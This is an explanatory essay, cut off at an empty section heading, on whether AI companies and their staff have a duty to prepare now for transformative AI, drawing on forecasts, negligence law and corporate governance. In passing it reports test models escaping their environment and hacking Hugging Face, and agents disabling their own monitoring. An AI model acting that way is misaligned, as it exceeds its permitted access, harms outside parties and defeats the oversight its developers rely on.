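# Whether technology companies should plan for transformative AI now

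## What is being asked of technology companies

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No AI system has done so yet. Several companies say they are working towards one, and some of their leaders warn that it could go badly wrong. On November 22, 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, according to News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). Many experts think AI that powerful is decades away. These companies and their employees therefore have to decide whether to prepare for the bad outcomes now, before anyone knows when such AI will arrive.

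### The terms

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined it by its consequences and left open how intelligent the machine would have to be. The definition is loose, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, conceded that most people who encountered it misunderstood it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought it was far from obvious when an advance would count, even with Karnofsky's examples, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs. The forecaster Nate Silver devised a scale that ranks credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10, which would put transformative AI at roughly level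 9 or above.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, but writers differ widely on how capable it must be. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined it as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, and in November 2026 he judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" there. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition, requiring a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

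Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that there is no agreed technical threshold for it. It might come about through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. Developers already let AI write code and run experiments for the next model, but no AI has yet produced its successor without people, and journalists often reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for that fully automated process.

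A company can plan for transformative AI without believing in superintelligence. AI might never become a better researcher than a good human, but its owner might be able to run a million copies of it day and night. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to stand in for human research labour would probably compress decades of technological progress into years or months. People would then face, in quick succession, decisions that are hard to reverse, such as those about new weapons of mass destruction or AI-enabled autocracy.

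The Forecasting Research Institute's survey suggests that a good many of the experts on its panel can imagine a transformation without AGI in the survey's demanding sense. On average, they gave a 24% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would match that of agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans, for a total of 35%. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it comes by 2039 (an 80% chance that it comes before 2100, times a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 if it comes at all). The comparison is rough because the 35% is a sum of averages and the 20% is a product of medians.

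### What counts as planning

Planning for transformative AI can involve commitments of very different weight, as the risk of model theft shows. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, think that China could probably steal the recipe for an automated AI researcher if a company trained one in the near future. In the lightest form of planning, staff write down who might take the model, what a thief could do with it and whether anyone would notice. A company that goes further hires security engineers, rebuilds its data centres and accepts that extra checks will slow its research. The heaviest form is a rule that binds the company to act at a stated point, for example to halt the training of any model that passes a certain test until outside inspectors have approved its security.

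Thinking about transformative AI costs a company a few salaries and leaves its options open. A binding rule may be easy for directors to adopt but much harder to follow when it applies, because a rival may be ahead by then. Outsiders can also check whether the company follows it. Much public talk about preparation stays closer to thinking than to binding rules. After Wang's post, Common Dreams quoted the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who complained that Wang had called on the industry for "meaningfully different actions" without hinting at what they might be.

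Planning for transformative AI also differs from forecasting when it will arrive. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than an arrival in 2027 would leave, and equally bad if it has no fallback for a later arrival. Because a plan has to cope with both cases, a company can do useful planning without a firm view on which is more likely.

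Planning also differs from managing harms that AI already causes, though the two overlap because the same safeguards may serve both. In 2026, test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into other organisations' platforms online. OpenAI briefly paused the training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was responding to a fault it already knew about. Deciding today what to do when a model can design its own successor would be planning, because nobody has such an incident to learn from.

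Stopping development is a separate proposal. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, ideally followed by an international agreement, and Fithian wants developers to stop training new frontier models immediately. A company can reject both demands and still prepare for transformative AI. Its plan would include a halt only if it adopted a rule that could require one.

### Which companies

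Technology companies have very different powers. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general models. They choose what to train, how to test it and when to release it, and they learn of new abilities before anyone else. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had not released the models behind its recent acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside frontier laboratories.

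A supplier of chips or cloud computing, such as Nvidia, may not train frontier models, but it decides who gets the machines and on what terms. A publisher of open models releases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download and alter. Once copies circulate, it cannot recall them or add a safeguard it forgot, so nearly all of its preparation has to come before release. A firm that only uses AI, such as a bank or hospital group, has no say in what others build, but it controls how much its own work depends on AI and whether its staff could carry on if a system failed or became too dangerous to run.

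Some companies have several of these roles at once. Google, for example, trains frontier models and also rents out computing power. A plan for its AI laboratory would not cover which customers its cloud business should turn away.

### When it might come

A timeline is a person's estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, and a careful one gives probabilities for a range of dates. In practice, each forecaster picks a milestone that is easier to recognise than transformative AI itself. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may be predicting, including the first system with a particular ability, its first impact on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

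The widest survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which questioned AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Metaculus is a public website where volunteers enter forecasts. AI Futures became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress published with 2027 as the most likely year for AGI and somewhat later medians. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports the view of Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, and the business magazine Inc. Russia reports that of his co-founder Shane Legg.

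| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI by the strict definition above | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | Most of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists (80% likely) |
| Superforecasters, same survey | Same | Median 2047 | Same |
| Metaculus, list of questions as of July 26, 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None |
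| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Same | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Same |
| Hassabis, in Kanchwala | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years | None reported |
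| Legg, in Inc. Russia | AGI | 65% by 2028, up from 50% | None reported |

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. A laboratory could replace its own researchers with AI long before anyone sold a system that beat good professionals in every desk job at a tolerable price. But forecasters also disagree about when similar capabilities will arrive. AI Futures gives at least a 35% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about something close to this, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, assuming AGI arrives this century.

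The Metaculus date also has problems. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the site's definition requires robotics, which lags behind, but omits the ability to work alone on long projects. A system could therefore qualify and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The site also seems to attract people with an unusual interest in AI. The laboratory leaders see unreleased systems, but they also sell AI. In November 2026 Anthropic was about to list its shares, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

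Individual forecasters have changed their timelines a lot. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) traces how several AI Futures researchers moved their dates later during 2025, and how two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that in April Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading developer would rather keep than its human programmers. In August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November 10 all of the authors thought 2027 likely. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of the acceleration they now infer below 4%.

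Such dates are early even among the people who worry most about AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a consensus in that community that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey predates the evidence that led AI Futures to revise its forecasts, and nobody knows how far that evidence would have shifted the survey panel's views.

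### What AI could do in late 2026

That evidence came from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that measures the abilities of AI systems. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and on November 5 they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, though people still direct the work.

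Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Employees who used the strongest internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is far more than a doubling of the overall pace, which suggests either that people overrate the help they get or that staff effort is only part of what limits progress.

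A second measure is the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five, based on how many hours the task takes a human expert. It stood at 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. On May 8 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that such tests favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. He cites OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, where the length of tasks completed at the same success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His objection also bears on METR's Anthropic estimate, because much of the evidence for that estimate comes from tasks with clear answers.

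Newer results have not settled the argument. On November 17 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's statement that this is its first released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement on OpenAI's own danger scale. Three days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had produced with the company's Claude model of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about prime numbers. Inc. Russia reports that by November 27 Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks, and that the main ones succeeded. Mathematicians had yet to work through the result, and the Clay Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not recognised it. Even if the proof is correct, it is a success in a field where a computer can verify the answer, and Naam treats such successes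 separately.

Informed estimates of when transformative AI might arrive range from next year to the second half of the century. Given that range, do a technology company's directors and employees have a duty to prepare for what transformative AI might do? If so, does the duty apply now, or only once the danger is clearly near? Would careful thought be enough to fulfill it, or would it take money and staff, or a promise that the company cannot easily take back?

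## Whether a company has a duty to prepare

The case for a duty to prepare takes an ordinary rule about carelessness and applies it to companies that build AI:

1. Whoever knowingly creates a risk of grave harm to others owes them reasonable care.
2. Where safeguards take years to build, reasonable care includes starting before the danger arrives.
3. Frontier developers say that their products could cause a catastrophe.
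4. Frontier developers therefore owe the people at risk preparation.

Reasonable care is a modest standard. A developer could prepare well and still cause a disaster, just as a careful driver may still hit a child. To show that a company has a duty to prepare now, the argument also needs another assumption, perhaps that the safeguards would take longer to build than the warning allows. Otherwise the company could wait for a clear sign of danger and then begin.

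### Profit and the safety of strangers

The economist Milton Friedman is the best-known opponent of such duties. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) argued that a corporate executive works for the company's owners and should do what they want, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". If the executive spends more on cutting pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies, the money comes from shareholders through lower returns, from customers through higher prices or from employees through lower wages. Friedman objected that the executive is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it without having been elected to do so.

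Friedman also doubted that executives would spend the money well, since running a company does not make anyone an expert on inflation. He anticipated the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics, and he rejected it. He thought people who argue this way have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and are trying to get undemocratically what they could not get by a vote. On this view, public safety is the state's task, and if voters want AI developers to spend more on safeguards, their representatives can pass a law.

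Much of the duty of care still applies under this argument, because the rules Friedman told executives to obey include negligence law. Elrick and Thies note that his famous slogan appears word for word only once in his writings, as the essay's headline. In his full sentence, he requires a business to stay "within the rules of the game", without deception or fraud.

Friedman's own account of markets also gives companies a reason to do more than the present rules require. He defended the market because, ideally, no one in it coerces anyone else and everyone takes part voluntarily. The people an AI catastrophe would kill have not agreed to the risk. If a company taxes its shareholders when it spends their money on strangers' safety, it also taxes strangers when it endangers them to raise the share price. Strangers cannot escape that tax by selling their shares, as shareholders who dislike the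 company's policy can.

Friedman's doubt about executives' expertise is also weaker here. An executive may know little about inflation, but the people who run a frontier developer know their own models better than any official does. A defender of his view could reply that the company should tell the government what it knows and let the government decide. That is a fair reply, but the company would first have to look for the dangers, which is already a form of preparation.

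Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, also wants the rules to come from outside the companies. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) compares an unregulated market to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half. But he adds that technology companies spend money to persuade officials not to regulate them. A company that does this cannot then say that safety is the state's responsibility.

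Strine also disputes the idea that shareholders profit only after a company has paid everyone it owes. He cites tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline, and says investors often keep their gains from companies that never fully compensate society for the damage. Compensation would work even less well after an AI catastrophe, whose damage could exceed everything the company owned, so companies have to take care beforehand.

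The main rival to Friedman's view is stakeholder theory. Zingales's *Friedman’s Principle, 50 years Later* traces the dispute back at least to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd debated it in the *Harvard Law Review*. R. Edward Freeman gave the theory its modern form in *Strategic Management* (1984), which defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect, or is affected by, a company's pursuit of its aims. Under this theory, managers should weigh the interests of all stakeholders, not just the owners.

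The stakeholders in transformative AI would include everyone alive. A manager who has to weigh everyone's interests can justify almost any decision, so stakeholder theory is a poor guide. Companies can also adopt its language without changing what they do. The Business Roundtable, a group of American chief executives, rejected the primacy of shareholder value in 2019, but Meaghe complained in the Financial Times a year later that business practice had not changed to match.

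The Boise State University textbook chapter *Who is Milton Friedman* suggests that people may exaggerate the differences between Friedman and stakeholder theory. The two nearly agree about the very worst outcomes, because a disaster that kills everyone also kills the shareholders. They disagree about harms that a company could survive and would never have to pay for, such as a cyberattack that criminals carry out with its model and that investigators never trace.

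The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out a narrower duty that is easier to apply. They give states the duty to protect people from abuses, and companies a separate responsibility not to harm people's rights. Companies keep that responsibility even if the state neglects its own duty, and obeying national law may not be enough to meet it. This contradicts the claim that only the state is responsible for safety.

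Under the principles, a company meets its responsibility mainly through due diligence. It looks for harms it is causing or might cause, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked and tells people what it did. According to the official commentary, companies should begin as early as possible when developing a new activity. A company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make impossible to repair. An AI catastrophe would meet both criteria. However, the principles are not a treaty, and a court cannot punish a company simply for ignoring them.

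### Should companies be guardians of humanity?

Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, has argued that technology companies should take on a much larger role. In November 2025 he spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, in what TechCentral (2025) described as DeepSeek's first public appearance in almost a year. He expected AI to take over most human work within ten to twenty years. He said technology companies should act as "guardians of humanity", at the very least by protecting human safety, and should then help to reshape the social order. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* translates the term as "defenders".

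TechRadar's *An AI executive's dire warnings about the future are chilling* accepts Chen's warning but criticizes his remedy. Its writer, Eric Hal Schwartz, argues that companies with products to sell cannot be trusted to limit a harm when doing so would threaten their business. He also objects that the companies whose products disrupted the existing order would get to design its replacement. He concedes that regulators have been slow and uneven, but wants governments, independent researchers and civil society to write the rules.

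Schwartz's complaint that a company has a motive to neglect its safeguards gives outsiders a reason to check them, but the company still has to build them. His complaint about reshaping society is a stronger objection to Chen's proposal. Friedman would have agreed with it, since the guardians would be levying taxes and making policy without being elected. The duty of care supports only the more modest part of what Chen said. A developer has to protect people from its own products, but that duty doesn't give it the authority to decide how people should live once the jobs have gone.

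### What a company can foresee

People can't guard against a danger that no sensible person would have foreseen, but negligence law must decide how likely a foreseeable harm has to be before they should. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman in the road. Balls had reached that road about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club could reasonably ignore so small a risk. In the second *Wagon Mound* case (1967), a ship's crew let oil leak into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Australia, held the ship's operators liable because the ship's engineer should have known that a fire was possible, though unlikely, and could have stopped the leak at no cost.

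The American judge Learned Hand put the same idea into a formula in 1947. A person is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that a future model will cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million, so a safeguard that halved the chance would be worth up to $50 million. If there is only a 1 in 4 chance that the model will arrive too soon for a late start on the safeguard to work, starting early is worth up to $12.5 million. These numbers are invented, but they show why disagreement about when the model will arrive does not remove the duty to prepare. A distant or doubtful date reduces how much the company should spend today, but only a very distant or very doubtful one would reduce it to nothing.

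The formula works badly for extreme losses. If the loss is the death of everyone, *L* is so large that even a tiny probability would justify any expense. Courts avoid this by setting aside risks that a reasonable person would dismiss, as the Lords did with the cricket ball. So anyone arguing for a duty has to show that catastrophe is a credible risk, not just that nobody can completely rule it out.

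Remoteness is a separate difficulty, because several other people may act between a developer's decision and a disaster. A spy might steal the model, and a terrorist group might then buy a copy and use it to design a weapon. But if the danger of a crime is what made the developer's conduct careless, it usually cannot avoid liability by blaming the criminal. Anthropic could hardly claim that a theft was unexpected, since it warned in the prospectus for its share sale of intrusions by foreign states and of people who might take jobs there under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

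In the same prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. A company that expects to run short of time later has a reason to start now on the safeguards that it can usefully begin before the dangerous model exists. For example, it can secure the building where the model will be trained, though it can't yet repair a flaw in a model that hasn't been designed.

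### Whether a company's warnings count against it

Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SpaceX gave 38 of more than 250 pages to risks. Lawyers write such pages partly to protect a company from disappointed investors, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. Some people also suspect AI companies of talking up the danger because it makes their products sound powerful.

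But Anthropic's leaders give similar warnings elsewhere. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that within six to twelve months AI might be capable of leading a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Either he meant it and the company knew of the danger, or the company misled the public. It cannot use the warning to show investors that it is candid and then call the warning a formality when someone asks about safeguards.

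American courts generally allow a plaintiff to use a company's own statements against it. Such statements are good evidence of what the company believed, but much weaker evidence that it was right. California is now relying on this kind of evidence. On November 16, 2026, it sued OpenAI over an attack in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

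Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had disabled their monitoring, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. OpenAI published both some months after the attack, so they are better evidence of what it can foresee now than of what it knew in July.

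Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, answered that the state had singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI may have a good complaint about unequal treatment, but this does little to rebut the charge that it could have seen the attack coming. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has yet tested the state's allegations.

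If written warnings help plaintiffs, a cautious lawyer might tell staff to stop writing them. American courts partly address a similar problem with repairs by generally refusing to treat a safety improvement made after an accident as proof that the company was careless before it. Otherwise, companies would hesitate to make improvements. Warnings written before an accident have no such general protection.

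Silence is also risky. When Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, the state's attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. A court can also ask what a reasonable company in the company's position would have foreseen, regardless of what it wrote down. By late 2026, so many developers had warned of catastrophe that a rival could not plausibly claim to be unaware of the risk.

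Strine thinks a company's ignorance of how its AI works should be "the exact opposite of a defense". At first, he would hold companies strictly liable for harm from the AI they use, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Later, a company might defend itself with reliable evidence that its system was safer than human decision-making alone. Strict liability would give companies a financial reason to prepare even for dangers they could not describe in detail, but it would add no incentive to prevent damage beyond what they could pay for.

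### Responsibility for the distant future

Negligence law developed around injuries to particular people who could go to court afterwards. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought modern technology had outgrown this kind of ethics. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that moral rules used to concern neighbours and near consequences because human action did not reach much further, but that technology had given people the power to damage the conditions of life for distant generations. He therefore proposed a new rule that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the continuation of genuine human life.

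Jonas modelled this responsibility on a parent's care for a newborn child. The parent has to act because the child is helpless and in the parent's power, and the child owes nothing in return. People not yet born are similarly helpless, since they can't bargain with a company or sue it. Jonas concluded that those who hold such power have a duty to find out what its distant effects might be. He also argued that when humanity's existence is at stake, they should give a forecast of disaster more weight than a forecast of success, because nobody has the right to gamble with humanity.

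Developers of transformative AI closely fit Jonas's description, and his duty to investigate supports at least the cheaper kinds of preparation. His advice about forecasts is harder to accept, because someone can imagine almost any choice ending in disaster, including the choice to give up an AI that might have cured diseases. A company that always acted on the gloomiest forecast might be unable either to build the system or to abandon it. Jonas also addressed his rule more to public policy than to private conduct, so a defender of Friedman could accept most of it and still argue that the government should pay for the preparation.

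The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that many people may contribute to a harm by following normal rules, without any of them intending it or causing it alone. Her best-known example was the sweatshop. A shopper in Chicago who buys a cheap shirt takes part in the system that makes such factories profitable, even though she has not locked anyone in one.

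Young distinguished two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, people look back at a harm, identify who is at fault and assign blame or damages. Under her social connection model, everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they deserve blame for past harm. How much each should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to act with others.

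The attack on Hugging Face raises questions about both kinds of responsibility. California wants a court to decide whether OpenAI was at fault in July. Whatever the court decides, OpenAI, the firms that sell it computing power and its paying customers still have to consider what its next models might do. A company can do this without admitting fault, which makes Young's account useful to people who would otherwise spend their time defending their record.

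It may also let them off too lightly. Martha Nussbaum argued in her foreword to Young's book that a person who neglects a forward-looking responsibility becomes guilty of that neglect as time passes. If Nussbaum is right, a developer that fails to prepare in 2026 cannot excuse itself after a disaster in 2030 by saying that its responsibility concerned only the future.

Maria Eitel became Nike's first vice-president of corporate responsibility in 1998, when the company was the public face of sweatshop labour. In Project Syndicate in 2023, she offered Nike's experience as a guide for AI companies, but she thought they would have less time to learn than Nike, whose crisis had unfolded relatively slowly.

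### What directors may do and what they must do

Delaware law, which governs the internal affairs of both Anthropic and OpenAI, gives directors wide discretion, although directors sometimes suggest that the law forces them to put profit first. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court will not second-guess their decision.

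An Illinois case from 1968 shows how far this deference can go. The president of the Chicago Cubs refused to install lights for night baseball, partly because he worried about the effect on the neighbourhood. A shareholder sued, arguing that the refusal was costing the team money, and the court dismissed the suit. Directors who spend heavily on security or delay a risky model should be at least as safe from liability if they can connect the decision to the company's long-term interest.

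There is a limit to how far directors can put other aims ahead of shareholder value. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, who had openly said they did not want to maximise the company's value for its shareholders. An AI developer can easily argue that preparing serves its shareholders, since a catastrophe could ruin the company along with everyone else. But the business judgment rule also protects directors who study the danger, decide in good faith to do little about it and turn out to be wrong.

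The duty of oversight is more definite. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have expected directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to the company's serious legal and safety problems. Directors breach this duty if they make no such effort or knowingly ignore such problems. Strine wrote the Delaware Supreme Court's 2019 opinion in a case about Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. The court let the case proceed.

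The board of a frontier developer would be in a similar position if it had never discussed whether the company's models could escape control. Strine's article recommends a separate committee for the dangers specific to a company's industry, because the audit committee is already busy with the accounts. Anthropic has set up a safety and risk committee, whose members, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

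Having a committee does much to meet the legal duty, even if the committee's judgement is poor, because a plaintiff has to prove bad faith. Courts have also been reluctant to apply the duty to pure business risk. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages. Courts might also treat a catastrophe that no existing law addresses as a business risk.

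Strine's discussion of Enron suggests that whether a safeguard would work when needed is a better test than whether a committee exists. The energy company claimed to have protected itself against a fall in its own share price, but the entities that were supposed to pay out held little except Enron shares. Directors who had asked how the protection would work when they needed it would have seen that it was worthless. The directors of an AI company could ask the same about any plan to have one AI model supervise another, since the supervising model may share the flaw that makes the other dangerous.

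### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people the company's conduct affects and against a public benefit named in its charter. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the sale of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary company. Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk the wrong owner for such an important public forum, but his offer was so high that their duty to shareholders left them little choice. A benefit corporation's directors could have weighed the public interest as well.

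The law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation decide how to balance competing interests. A court will uphold their decision if it is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that a person of sound judgement could have approved. The directors must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but need not publish the report unless the company's own rules require it.

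The status does remove one of Friedman's objections. He accepted that owners may set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, and that its managers should then serve that purpose. Anthropic told investors before the share sale that pursuing its public benefit might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Anyone who bought shares on November 19, 2026, the day the company went public, has little ground to call its spending on safeguards an unauthorised tax.

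The balancing duty's main weakness is enforcement. Under Delaware law, the people a benefit corporation might harm cannot sue over a breach. Only shareholders can, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Many investors in Anthropic, which is worth more than $1 trillion, could meet the $2 million threshold, but they may not want to sue a company for putting their profits first.

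Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in its performance. Boston 25 News sets out how the seven board seats are filled:

| Seats | Who chooses |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | The other shareholders, among whom the seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote |
| One | The trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent |

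The trust can remove its own directors, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive or overrule a decision by management. Gadinis doubts that it could replace a majority of the board in a dispute. The founders' share of the vote was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the drafts of the prospectus and finds that the first had no special share for the founders and left control with the trust. The final arrangement protects Anthropic's mission better from impatient investors than from the founders.

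State attorneys general have legal power over OpenAI because they oversee charities, and a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business arm. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025) reports that OpenAI placed its safety committee under the charity and agreed to add two independent members, one of them a safety expert. The two offices check on the company every quarter, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she would sue if she had to.

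California sued first, but it relied on its laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, which also apply to ordinary companies. OpenAI's history also shows that formal power may not be enough. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls that the charity's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. He was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

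### Where the duty weakens

The argument fits frontier developers best. They create the risk, know more about it than anyone else and can still change the design. Their duty includes acting on the danger as well as thinking about it, because safeguards such as secure data centres take money and time. It may also include adopting a binding rule, such as a promise to halt training at a stated point, depending on how far the directors can trust their own future judgement. If they expect commercial pressure to be strongest when the danger is greatest, reasonable care may include committing themselves beforehand. They may reply that a halt would achieve nothing if their rivals carried on, an excuse that needs separate treatment.

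A publisher of open models owes the same care. It cannot excuse itself by saying that someone else removed the safeguards, because it knows that people who download open models often alter them. The duty is smaller if the model is well behind the frontier and adds little to what a criminal could already obtain. Chen's employer, DeepSeek, publishes open models, so it would have to take most of its precautions before release.

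For a supplier of chips or cloud computing, the duty is weaker because its customers decide what to build. The Guiding Principles distinguish companies that cause or contribute to a harm from those merely linked to it through a business partner, which should use whatever influence they have. Nvidia has a lot of influence because many developers depend on its chips. For Nvidia, the duty might mean knowing who its large customers are and deciding in advance what it would do if one of them lost control of a model. It would not require checking every experiment that runs on its hardware.

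Most of the argument does not apply to a bank or hospital group that only uses AI, because it has made no frontier model and has seldom warned anyone of a catastrophe. It still has a duty to take care in how it uses the technology. Strine suggests that a bank's directors should have someone show them how its loan-screening AI works and what checks are in place. To prepare for more powerful systems, the bank might also ensure that enough staff could still judge a loan without the software. That would cost little, and the bank would also need those staff during an ordinary software breakdown.

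## What employees owe

A company can take reasonable care only through the people who work for it. At a frontier developer, one person chooses the training data, another writes the code that rewards the model for good answers, another tests the result and another sells it. If the model later helps someone kill thousands of people, each of these employees can say, perhaps correctly, that the disaster would have happened without their work.

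### Many hands

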